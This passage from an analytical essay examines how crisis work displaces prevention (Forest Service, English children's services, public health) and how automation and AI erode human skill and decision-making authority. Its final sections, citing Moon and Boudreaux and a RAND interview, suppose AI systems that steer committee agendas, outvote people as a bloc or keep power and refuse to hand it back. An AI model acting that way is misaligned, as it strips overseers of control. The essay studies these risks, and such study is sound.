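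Repenning and colleagues then simulated a firm that was doing all its planning and gave it extra work for one year. With 20% more work, quality fell for a while and then recovered. With 25% more, the firm never recovered, even though its workload returned to normal the following year. These percentages come from a simulation, and Repenning and colleagues say that a real company's exact tipping point is difficult to find. The more useful finding is probably the general one that the busier staff are in normal times, the smaller the shock needed to push the firm past the point of recovery. The same is true in the worked example, where a requirement of 80 inspections leaves no margin and a requirement of 70 leaves quite a lot.

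The result depends on the assumptions that urgent projects always come first and that early planning saves more work than it takes. The firm would not tip if managers protected planning time or if planning were useless. For an inspectorate, the second assumption depends on whether routine visits prevent outbreaks.

Repenning and colleagues recommend keeping some staff unassigned, cancelling weak projects early and changing the schedule when a project runs into trouble. They also warn overstretched firms against buying new tools to catch up, because learning the tools adds work when staff have the least time for it. An inspectorate can't cancel its response to an outbreak, so it depends more on having spare staff, but inspectors with no assigned work are easy for a finance ministry to cut.

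### How careful managers overload their own staff

This decline can start without a crisis, and without a manager having a low opinion of the staff. *Capability erosion dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016) studies two software organisations that started in similar settings and then diverged. It attributes the decline to an "adaptation trap", in which managers look for the best workload by trial and error and settle on one that is too high.

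Rahmandad's earlier working paper, *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, uses 70 interviews and a simulation to explain the mechanism in two products at one large technology company. A manager gives the developers a little more work and sees them release more features, so she adds more, and stops when further pressure no longer helps. This is an unreliable way to find the limit because some of the consequences are delayed. Hurried developers make more mistakes, and customers don't report them until months after the release. By the time the repair work arrives, the manager has already set a workload that leaves no room for it.

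A longer delay makes the trap worse. So does adjusting the workload more quickly, because managers can then raise it further before they see any bad results. Frequent performance reviews could therefore make the problem worse if they measure only what staff produced that month.

The team behind the product "Alpha", about 150 people, spent between 30% and 50% of its development resources at various times on fixes for individual customers, while the team behind the product "Beta", just over 80 people, spent less than 10%. Alpha had once led its market, but its sales had fallen so low that people doubted it would survive. Its developers were also building on old code with many faults, which made new mistakes more likely. Rahmandad thinks a product in this condition may be beyond saving because the repairs would cost so much. However, Alpha had also been through several acquisitions and mergers,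 which could explain some of its trouble.

An inspectorate could fall into the same trap by expecting more visits from each inspector. The monthly count would rise at once, but if inspectors achieved this by looking less carefully, the hazards they missed might not make anyone ill for years.

### Many small interruptions

Small, familiar interruptions can together push an organisation over its limit. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) begins with the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Both planes had been diverted there after a bomb exploded at another airport. The KLM crew then had to deal with a strict limit on their duty hours, a runway too narrow for normal manoeuvres, garbled messages from the tower and drifting cloud. Rudolph and Repenning argue that none of these problems was especially unusual, and that much of the harm came from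 how many there were.

In Rudolph and Repenning's model, interruptions wait in a queue, and a longer queue causes more stress. Moderate stress makes people work faster, which shortens the queue. Beyond a certain point, stress makes them slower and more prone to error, so the queue grows and the stress rises further. When Rudolph and Repenning raised the rate of interruptions by 100% for one simulated minute, the crew recovered. When they raised it by 120%, performance collapsed.

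Average workload was a poor predictor of collapse. In another pair of simulations, interruptions arrived at the same average rate but varied twice as much in the second. The first crew coped throughout, while the second collapsed after about an hour, when several interruptions happened to come close together. Adding people or improving teamwork made a collapse less likely but didn't rule it out. By the same reasoning, several crises close together could still overwhelm an inspectorate with enough staff for an average year.

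This model is hard to apply to agencies that decline over years, though. It rests on the Yerkes-Dodson law, the idea that performance rises and then falls as stress increases. The law came from experiments that gave mice electric shocks, and psychologists dispute how widely it holds. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for emergencies that last minutes or hours, but note that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find the pattern. An inspectorate in a capability trap also loses its training, whereas a crew that has lost control of its queue still has it. The model therefore supports the idea that overload can have a threshold, but provides little evidence about lasting loss of capacity.

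### From firms to public agencies

Almost all of this evidence comes from case studies of companies and from simulations that the same small group of researchers built to explain them. A simulation can show that a trap follows from certain assumptions, but not how many organisations are in one. Case studies of troubled improvement programmes do not show how often organisations neglect maintenance for a while and then recover fairly easily. Some organisations do recover from serious trouble, including the Du Pont chemical plants and the BP refinery in Ohio that Repenning and Sterman describe.

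Landry and Sterman suggest that the same trap exists in public transport, foster care, prisons, schools and healthcare. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, since earlier research had focused on manufacturing and petrochemicals. They also warn that decline can reinforce itself for other reasons. For example, a power company that loses customers may raise prices to cover its fixed costs, which drives away more customers.

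To show that a public agency is in a capability trap, a researcher would need to find that crisis work took staff or money from prevention, and that the loss of prevention then caused more crises. Underfunding alone can leave an agency just as weak without either happening. Restoring the money early enough would stop that decline, but an agency in the trap might spend the restored money on the next crisis.

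## Public services in which crisis spending displaced prevention

The US Forest Service, which manages 193 million acres of national forest and grassland, is probably the best-documented case of a public agency whose crisis work displaced its other work. Its crisis work is fighting wildfires, and its main preventive work is fuel reduction, which means thinning trees and setting small controlled fires (prescribed burns) so that later wildfires have less to burn. Children's services in England went through a similar shift after 2010. US public health preparedness has a reputation for cycles of panic and neglect, but it is a weaker example than the other two.

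### How firefighting took over the Forest Service's budget

The U.S. Forest Service spent 16% of its budget on fire programmes in 1995 and 52% in 2015, according to its report *The Rising Cost of Fire Operations*. Between 1998 and 2015, its fire staff more than doubled to over 12,000, while its forest management staff fell from about 18,000 to fewer than 11,000.

A budgeting rule caused much of this. Each year the agency had to set aside the average cost of firefighting over the previous ten years from its ordinary budget. As firefighting became more expensive, the average rose and left less for everything else. From 2014 to 2015 the firefighting budget grew by $115 million, and other programmes lost the same amount.

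When a fire season cost more than average, the Forest Service took money from other programmes to keep fighting, which was called "fire borrowing". GAO's *Wildfire Suppression* (2004) found that costs had exceeded the firefighting budget nearly every year since 1990, and that the Forest Service and the Department of the Interior, which manages other federal land, transferred more than $2.7 billion from other programmes from 1999 to 2003. Congress later replaced about 80% of it, but by then the agencies had cancelled or delayed projects, including some that would have improved their firefighting. Late repayment also does little to help prescribed burns, which need cool, damp weather and may be possible for only a few weeks a year.

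However, the 52% figure overstates the squeeze on prevention, because until 2018 the fire budget also paid for fuel reduction (Congressional Research Service, *Forest Service Appropriations*). The Forest Service's fuel-reduction money rose from $65 million in 1999 to more than $290 million in 2005 (Congressional Research Service, 2005), so for several years prevention grew alongside firefighting.

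After that, funding for firefighting grew much faster than funding for prevention. In the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Wildfire Management*, which combines the two agencies and adjusts for inflation, firefighting funding rose from $1.3 billion in 2011 to $3.7 billion in 2020. Funding for fuel reduction rose from $623 million to $639 million, with a low of $494 million in 2013. The Forest Service's total budget grew by 36% over the same period, so a shrinking total can't explain why prevention funding barely grew.

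The Forest Service's deepest cuts were to work that the public rarely thinks of as fire prevention. Between 2001 and 2015, its inflation-adjusted funding fell by 64% for land-management planning, 35% for inventory and monitoring, and 24% for vegetation and watershed work. Planning and monitoring help the agency decide which forests to treat first, so cutting them removed some of its capacity to prevent fires.

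The need for firefighting also rose. Wildfires burned about 8 million acres a year between 2017 and 2021, more than double the average for 1987 to 1991, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Wildfires* (2022). Fire seasons grew longer as the climate warmed, and more people built homes near forests.

Some of that need came from earlier firefighting. In the 1930s the Forest Service adopted a policy of putting out every fire (Sommer, 2026, *Trump administration falls behind on wildfire prevention with risky fire season ahead*). Many North American forests had evolved with frequent small fires that cleared the undergrowth, and without those fires the undergrowth built up. Putting out a mild fire can therefore make a later one more severe, even if firefighting takes nothing from the prevention budget. This makes the trap worse than the one Repenning and Sterman found in factories, where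 repairing a machine doesn't make it more likely to break down again.

### What the 2018 law fixed

Congress first tried to stop fire borrowing with a reserve account it began funding in 2010. The Forest Service still borrowed in four of the next several years, according to *Wildfire Suppression Operations Reserve Fund* (2026), a fact sheet from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A 2018 law froze the amount the Forest Service must find for firefighting in its ordinary budget at the 2015 level of about $1 billion and, from 2020, let Congress pay for costs above that from a separate fund. Congress has put the maximum into that fund every year, including $2.85 billion for the two agencies in fiscal 2026.

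In 2025, the Forest Service received $8.6 billion in regular funding, of which $2.4 billion went into the separate fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Forest Service* brief. The fire figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for Wildfire Management* (2025) imply that fire took about 56% of that total, but only 39% of the $6.2 billion outside the fund. With the separate fund, firefighting costs could keep growing without automatically shrinking everything else.

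This did not necessarily restore prevention. The Forest Service and Department of the Interior's *Summary of Federal Wildland Fire Fuels Management Accomplishments* gives the acres treated each fiscal year since 2003. Its totals include acres where wildfires happened to clear fuel. The table below separates these from acres the Forest Service treated deliberately.

| Fiscal year | Prescribed burns (million acres) | Thinning and other work | Total deliberate work | Wildfire acres also counted |
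|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1.67 | 1.62 | 3.29 | 0.31 |
| 2015 | 1.13 | 0.76 | 1.89 | 0.44 |
| 2017 | 1.12 | 0.77 | 1.89 | 0.72 |
| 2024 | 2.19 | 1.13 | 3.32 | 0.36 |
| 2025 | 1.17 | 0.97 | 2.14 | 0.87 |

Deliberate work fell by more than 40% between 2009, when economic stimulus money had increased it, and 2015. It did not return to about the 2009 level until 2023. The 2018 law does not fully explain this recovery, because the agency still treated only 2.0 million acres in 2020, the first year of the new fund. The lasting rise came after Congress also voted large sums for fuel reduction in the 2021 infrastructure law and the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act.

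Breakthrough Journal's *U.S. Wildfire Mitigation Funding Hit New Highs in 2024, Now What?* gives a less favorable assessment of what this money bought. It notes that Congress reduced regular funding for fuel reduction as the extra money arrived, although a change in how the agency accounts for salaries makes the drop look larger than it was. The two agencies have identified 117 million acres at high or very high risk. At the 2024 pace, they would need about two decades to treat that much land once, and undergrowth would grow back in the meantime.

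### Why prevention fell again in 2025

In 2025 the Forest Service's deliberate fuel-reduction work fell by 36%, and its prescribed burning fell by 47%. The official total fell much less because it includes wildfire acres, which more than doubled. Funding for fuel reduction was the same as in 2024, so this time the agency had the money but didn't get the work done.

The Forest Service told Sommer that staff were busy fighting fires, and that conditions in the Southeast were wrong for burning after Hurricane Helene left a lot of debris. But burning also fell in several states that the hurricane didn't reach. The agency had lost 5,860 people, or 16% of its workforce, in the first half of 2025, as the Trump administration reduced the size of government. The agency's reasons and the staff losses probably each explain part of the decline, but the figures don't show how much.

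Firefighter numbers held up much better. The agency had hired about 9,700 by early March 2026, slightly more than it had a year earlier, and in June it said it was fully staffed with seasonal firefighters (Siegler 2026, *Trump's Forest Service says it's fully staffed as fires erupt in*). Bobbie Scopa of Grassroots Wildland Firefighters, an advocacy group, told Sommer that the staff losses elsewhere still matter. For example, the agency can't hire crews to thin a forest without a contracting officer.

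It isn't clear how much expertise left with these people. The Forest Service lost 28% of employees with less than five years' service but only 8% of those with more, according to Outdoor Life's *We’re Having Our Worst Wildfire Season Year in a Decade*. In the invented food inspectorate, the older staff retired and left nobody who could train successors. The Forest Service still has most of the staff who could train new hires, so its loss is easier to repair, but only if it hires again before they retire. In July, Colman (2026) reported in *Forest Service overhaul puts wildfire science on chopping block* that the agency is also considering closing research offices, a third of which work on climate adaptation and wildfire prevention.

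Money and trained staff may not be enough to get preventive work done. In 2020 the forest ecologist Matthew Hurteau and his colleagues began planning a prescribed burn in the Teakettle Experimental Forest in California, which had gone without a major wildfire since 1865. They had more than $5 million from the state fire agency, but the Forest Service first had to complete environmental reviews. Hurteau said the reviews took far too long and local leaders lacked the will to push the burn through. In August 2025 a wildfire burned the whole experimental forest in a day and killed many of its oldest trees.

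The Department of the Interior (2025) asked to merge the Forest Service's firefighting with its own in a new US Wildland Fire Service. Congress ordered a feasibility study, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *US Forest Service Wildfire Spending Accounts* (2026), but the administration asked again to move the money in its 2027 budget. That budget would also cut funding for managing the national forests, which now includes fuel reduction, by 24% (Hill Heat, *A Review of the President’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026). A separate fire service could free the remaining foresters to work on prevention all year, but it could also leave them without the crews they need for prescribed burns.

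The extra infrastructure money runs out in 2026, and the separate firefighting fund expires after fiscal 2027. If Congress renews neither, the Forest Service will be close to where it was in 2015, but with higher firefighting costs.

### Children's services in England

English councils run two broad kinds of service for families in difficulty. Early intervention, such as family support, tries to stop problems from becoming serious. Late intervention includes child protection and care for children who can't live safely at home. Councils must by law protect a child at risk of serious harm, but they have much more freedom over how much early help to offer. They are in a similar position to the inspection office in the earlier worked example, which had to complete 80 inspections a quarter whatever its condition.

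Councils' spending on early intervention fell by 44% in real terms over the twelve years to 2022-23, while spending on late intervention rose by 57%, or £3.6 billion, according to *Children's services spending reports* by the children's charity NSPCC (2024). In 2022-23 councils spent £9.9 billion on late intervention and £2.2 billion on all early intervention, less than the £2.4 billion they spent on residential care alone. These figures imply that early intervention's share of combined early and late spending fell from about 38% to 18%.

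The combined spending rose by nearly a fifth, so the shift was not simply the result of councils spending less. *Children's services spending slashed in half, charities warn* (Eichler, 2021) reported estimates that central government funding available for children's services fell by 24% in real terms between 2010-11 and 2019-20, from £9.9 billion to £7.5 billion. Councils had to spend more on children in care with less funding, and they cut the service that they were legally allowed to reduce.

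The charities argue that cutting early help caused the rise in crisis spending. Pro Bono Economics' *Written evidence (PSC0076)* (2021), submitted to Parliament by the research charity that produced most of these figures, calls this a "vicious circle". The claim is plausible and fits the timing, but national totals can't establish it. Poverty could also push more families into crisis, and higher prices for care places would raise spending even if the number of children in care stayed the same. The charities that commissioned the research also campaign for more early help.

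Comparing councils might show whether the charities are right. Between 2010-11 and 2019-20, early intervention spending fell by 73% in Barnsley, 57% in Bexley and 2% in Bedford. If the charities are right, the number of children in care should later have risen most where the cuts were deepest, even among councils with similar levels of poverty. A fair comparison would be difficult because many of the deepest cuts were in the poorest areas, which had more children at risk to begin with.

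Spending on early intervention may have passed its low point. *Early intervention cuts trigger crisis interventions* (Mahony, 2022) reported that it had roughly halved by 2020-21. Later analyses put the fall since 2010-11 at 46% by 2021-22 and 44% by 2022-23, and *A long road to recovery* (Larkham and Ren, 2025) put it at 42% by 2023-24. These small changes could partly reflect revised data. If they are real, spending is recovering by about two percentage points a year and at that pace would take another two decades to return to its 2010-11 level.

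New money hasn't yet shifted the balance from crisis services to prevention. When councils increased their spending by £800 million in 2021-22, 81% of the increase went to crisis services, according to the National Children's Bureau's *Council budgets buckling under soaring costs for children's social care*. The government has since put £270 million into reforming the system, about an eighth of what early intervention has lost each year. Larkham and Ren's figures end in March 2024, too early to show what that money achieved. The National Children's Bureau's *Children's Charities Coalition urges the Chancellor to turbocharge long-term investment* calls for a longer-term settlement.

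Spending figures can't show how much expertise the councils lost. Experienced family workers who leave take with them their knowledge of local families, schools and doctors, and a new grant doesn't bring it back. But many of these workers may have moved into child protection and could return.

### Panic and neglect in public health

Disease outbreaks tend to bring emergency funding that disappears once people stop worrying. After Ebola reached the United States in 2014, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency funds. In 2016, while Congress was arguing about how to fund the response to Zika, a virus that can cause birth defects, the Obama administration moved more than $500 million of the Ebola money to Zika. This was much like fire borrowing, since money for one outbreak was used for another. Some reforms do last, such as the national public health agency that Canada created in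 2004 after the SARS outbreak.

COVID-19 brought far more funding, but most of it was temporary. The main federal grant that helps US states and cities prepare for health emergencies was $735 million in both 2025 and 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). The group, which campaigns for public health funding, wants $1 billion. The funding at issue in recent cuts includes more than $12 billion in pandemic-era grants, according to Public Health Watch's *A weekly roundup of public health news*. A health department can use a temporary grant to buy laboratory equipment, but it will struggle to offer scientists long-term jobs.

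Much of the emergency money for COVID-19 paid for both response and preparedness, so the response did not displace preparedness in the way that firefighting displaced forest planning. The sharpest losses came later, from political decisions. In 2025 the Trump administration cut thousands of federal public health jobs. It then proposed a 2026 budget for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, that was 53% below the 2024 level, according to ASPPH, an association of public health schools.

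The Nation's Health reports that Congress rejected that budget and protected the CDC's programmes, but the White House has proposed similar cuts for 2027. Keeping the grant at $735 million prevented a larger loss but restored no funding, and inflation reduces the grant's value each year.

There are signs that skilled people are leaving public health. Scott Becker, who heads the Association of Public Health Laboratories, told The Nation's Health that the number of public health laboratory scientists has already fallen across the country. Alabama's health officer, Scott Harris, warned that without staff to plan for emergencies the state will be less ready for the next one, according to Alabama Political Reporter (2025). In *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (September 2026), Trust for America's Health blamed the system's weakness on decades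 of low funding as well as the recent cuts. Counts of laboratory scientists before and after each outbreak would show whether the workforce recovers between crises or ends each cycle smaller, which budget figures alone don't show.

### Which of these losses could become permanent

Up to 2024, the squeeze on the Forest Service's prevention work looks reversible. The acreage it deliberately treated rose by about three-quarters in the seven years after 2017, once Congress had changed the funding rule and paid for more prevention. That rise would be hard to explain if the agency had already lost too much capacity to recover. It had lost 39% of its land-management staff by 2015 and still treated as many acres as before, perhaps with the help of contractors. However, acreage is an imperfect measure, because an acre of easy land far from any town counts the same as an acre of the most dangerous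 land.

England's shift also looks reversible in principle, but much more slowly. A council that wants to rebuild early help has to pay for it while still paying for the children already in care, and any savings may take years to arrive. The worked example had the same problem, since restoring training time made output worse before it got better. The Forest Service avoided this problem because Congress paid for firefighting separately and added money for prevention. The £270 million offered to English councils is small next to the nearly £10 billion a year they spend on late intervention.

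Public health has the strongest signs of lost expertise, but the losses are too recent to call lasting. The Forest Service's 2025 losses are equally recent, and they are a better test of the threshold idea because the agency kept its fuel-reduction money. If it hires and trains new staff and its prevention work still doesn't recover after several years, that would be evidence of a threshold. None of the three cases provides this evidence yet. The old trees lost at Teakettle can't be recovered, but the agency could still carry out the next burn in time.

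The second premise holds that crisis work itself erodes preventive capacity. The Forest Service before 2018 fits this well, because rising fire costs took money directly from other programmes. In the other two cases, and in the Forest Service after 2024, much of the damage began when elected governments cut funding or staff. Crisis work influenced where those cuts fell. Children in care kept their funding and firefighters mostly kept their jobs, while family support and forest thinning were less protected. There is therefore good support for a modest version of the premise, that an agency short of money or staff for any reason tends to protect its crisis work at the expense of prevention. A later government can undo such cuts, but it will face the same pressure to spend on crises first.

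## How handing tasks to automated systems erodes human skill and authority

Software played little part in the loss of preventive work at the Forest Service and England's councils. But the second premise is that delegation also weakens institutions, which can happen in several ways. In the hypothetical food inspectorate, staff lost skill because they reviewed only one score in fifty. Their replacements made too few visits to learn the job, so the office also lost its means of training successors. It lost authority too, because the software eventually determined which plants anyone looked at.

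### Skills that people stop using

Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Operators who haven't controlled a process for months tend to overcorrect. They usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. And if the computer weighs more information than a person can, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, as when an inspector reviews a risk score based on thousands of temperature readings.

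Bainbridge also thought that the first generation of operators could hide the problem. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run plants manually, but later operators would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because they give operators the least practice. A finance ministry that bought a system to save money is likely to resist that spending.

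Her paper is mostly argument, but researchers have since tested airline pilots. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as tracking their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. In a 2016 study of 126 pilots, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann found that those with less recent practice flew a manual landing approach less precisely. Neither study followed the same pilots for years, so they can't show how fast skills fade, but they suggest that some fade much sooner than others.

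### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to highlight suspicious growths in late 2021. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the same 19 doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

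These doctors had about 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI wasn't helping. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

The AI may not have caused any of the drop in detection, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long they spent looking. She also worries about differences between the two groups of patients. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found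 adenomas in only 25.3% of the later patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier ones. The AI may have only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

A longer Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between the first and last phases almost vanished after the researchers adjusted for the patients' characteristics.

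The Norwegian trial's margins of error are wide enough to include a small decline, but probably not one as large as the Polish study found. But the AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may not have come to rely on it. Some of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. Together, the two studies leave it quite uncertain whether AI makes doctors worse at finding polyps unaided.

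### Learning with the help switched on

People who work with AI from their first day may never learn the skills that experienced doctors or pilots could lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* on people learning an unfamiliar programming library. According to InfoQ (2026), 52 mostly junior engineers completed two coding tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain, but scored 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment, reports that the gap was widest on debugging questions. This is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code need to notice its errors.

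Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern among 55 computing students who wrote three short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89% against 69%) but lower on questions about them afterwards (41% against 53%). Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT group had apparently learned less to begin with. Some questions were about details of the submitted code, so part of the gap may exist only because people remember code better when they wrote it themselves.

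Other experiments have not found that using AI erodes skill. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found that students who had studied with AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a later test without it, and that a smaller gain remained after a week. Excluding students who broke the rules on the first test leaves a gain of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identify them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no sign that using AI harmed people's performance immediately after they lost access to it.

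How people use AI may explain much of this disagreement. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) surveys the experiments. In one set of trials it covers, with 1,222 participants, AI help worsened people's later performance without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students who gained most had asked the AI to explain concepts. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and better learners may simply ask for explanations more often.

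The design of the software seems to matter too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which secondary school pupils did worse at maths without help after practising with an unrestricted chatbot, while a version built to tutor them largely avoided the harm. It also cautions that such experiments don't establish a durable loss of skill. The longest study it cites covers 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. Homework scores rose after students adopted AI, but closed-book exam scores fell. The researchers did not assign AI at random, so the students who adopted it may have differed in other ways.

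Time pressure probably pushes people towards the harmful kind of use. A new inspector with forty risk scores to review before lunch will take the answer without asking the software to explain it. An office already caught in a capability trap could therefore learn less from the same software than a well-staffed one.

### Fewer people starting out

AI could also reduce the number of people who start learning a job. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals expect AI to take over a kind of work and so stop investing in people's ability to do it. An employer sees little point in training a junior who will take ten years to become expert, and a student sees little point in applying. This can start before AI can do the expert's job. If the expected progress doesn't arrive, the institution may have neither the experts nor a machine that can replace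 them.

The consequences take a long time to appear. Suppose an inspectorate needs 20 senior inspectors, who each train for ten years and then serve for twenty. One retires and one qualifies each year. If the office stops taking trainees for five years, it still has 20 senior inspectors ten years after the freeze began, because people already in training keep qualifying. Nobody qualifies for the next five years, and the number falls to 15. If the director notices in year 12 and doubles the intake, the extra inspectors do not qualify until year 22.

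One office could avoid the shortage by hiring experienced inspectors from elsewhere, but only if another employer is training them. Each employer would prefer that its rivals pay for the training, especially if everyone expects the skill to be worth less in ten years.

There is some evidence that fewer young people are starting careers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, although total headcount had not discernibly fallen. A Statistics Canada study covered by Head Topics in November found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with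 little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, was at least partly responsible.

Even the US gap doesn't establish anticipatory disinvestment. Firms may be hiring fewer juniors because AI already does junior work well, whatever they expect of it in ten years. This would still reduce the supply of future experts, but it would need a different remedy. Better forecasts might persuade an employer who is too pessimistic about human experts to hire more juniors, but they wouldn't persuade one who is already saving money by hiring fewer.

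Mathematics offers more direct evidence about expectations. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. AI systems had been solving well-known open problems during those months, and almost everyone answered before OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. The responses are consistent with the start of anticipatory disinvestment, but respondents were reporting intentions or fears, and the people most worried about AI may have been the most likely to respond. Enrolment and departures over the next few years will be better evidence.

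The juniors who do get jobs may learn less from their seniors. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, found that in 12 of 13 accounts they had stopped asking colleagues how to implement something because AI already answered. They still asked about business rules and larger design decisions. This may be a good use of seniors' time, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior has misunderstood.

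Strict entry tests might preserve some of the supply of skilled recruits. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern that suggests AI use was associated with slower improvement among most of them, but not among those linked to elite contests that forbid AI. The paper suggests that qualifying for these contests filters out people who let AI do their practice for them. An inspectorate could test recruits similarly, though it could select only from those who apply.

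### Who gets to decide

An institution can keep its experts but stop letting them decide anything. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to measure this with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

Moon and Boudreaux's central concept is the *decisive coalition*. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) informally defines a set of voters as decisive for option *x* over option *y* if the group ranks *x* above *y* whenever every voter in the set does. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

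A hypothetical committee of five people decides by majority vote which food plants to inspect first. Any three members who agree can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, each made up only of humans. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI could change this.

The first is to remove people. If the ministry automates part of the committee's work and abolishes two seats, any two of the remaining three members can decide, and there are only three minimal coalitions. If it abolishes two more, one person decides everything. Each member who stays gains power and so has little reason to object.

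The second route is to give AI a vote. Suppose that all five people stay, and the ministry adds AI members that always vote the same way:

| AI votes added | Votes needed to win | People the AI bloc needs on its side | People needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 | Impossible |

If two AI members join a committee of five people that decides by simple majority, 30 of the 35 possible four-vote majorities include an AI. If four join, the people can defeat AI members who vote together only if all five people agree, even though each person still has a vote. Copies of the same model might well vote alike, so counting AI members as independent would understate their influence.

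In the third route, agenda control, humans still cast every vote, but AI picks the options. A standard voting paradox illustrates the effect. Asked where to start, two members rank dairies first, canneries second and packing houses third. Two others rank canneries first, packing houses second and dairies third. The fifth ranks packing houses first, dairies second and canneries third. Dairies beat canneries by three votes to two, canneries beat packing houses by four to one, and packing houses beat dairies by three to two. Software that shortlists two of the three options can therefore make any option win by choosing the right pair. The committee still has its ten all-human coalitions, so counting votes would not reveal the change.

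Human officials and committee chairs have always had some power to decide which options others consider. Members can protect themselves if they can add an option to the list, but they have to know the option exists. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and democracy (2025) treats setting the agenda as a core democratic function that people can't outsource without undermining what makes it worthwhile.

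Moon and Boudreaux identify a terminal state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This definition isn't specific to AI. A jury that must be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, containing all twelve jurors, and they are fully in charge. *Arrovian juntas*, a mathematical paper on voting, describes such a coalition as an oligarchy in which every member has a veto. It therefore matters a great deal whether the last coalition consists of twelve jurors, one dictator or a group of AI systems.

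The mathematics also doesn't explain why the terminal state should be permanent. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons: AI systems in control might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing systems embedded in so many decisions would be costly. The second and third could apply to an ordinary inspectorate, but the first requires AI that outsiders can't overrule. The invented ministry could abolish the AI votes at any time, unless it had handed over its own decisions in the same way.

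Boudreaux also suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations. A falling rate could be a warning sign, but it could equally mean that the recommendations have improved. To tell the difference, someone would have to judge a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation first.

### What people hand over in conversation

Individuals can also give up decisions in conversations with AI. *Who's in Charge?* used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, replacing their moral judgments or making value-laden decisions for them.

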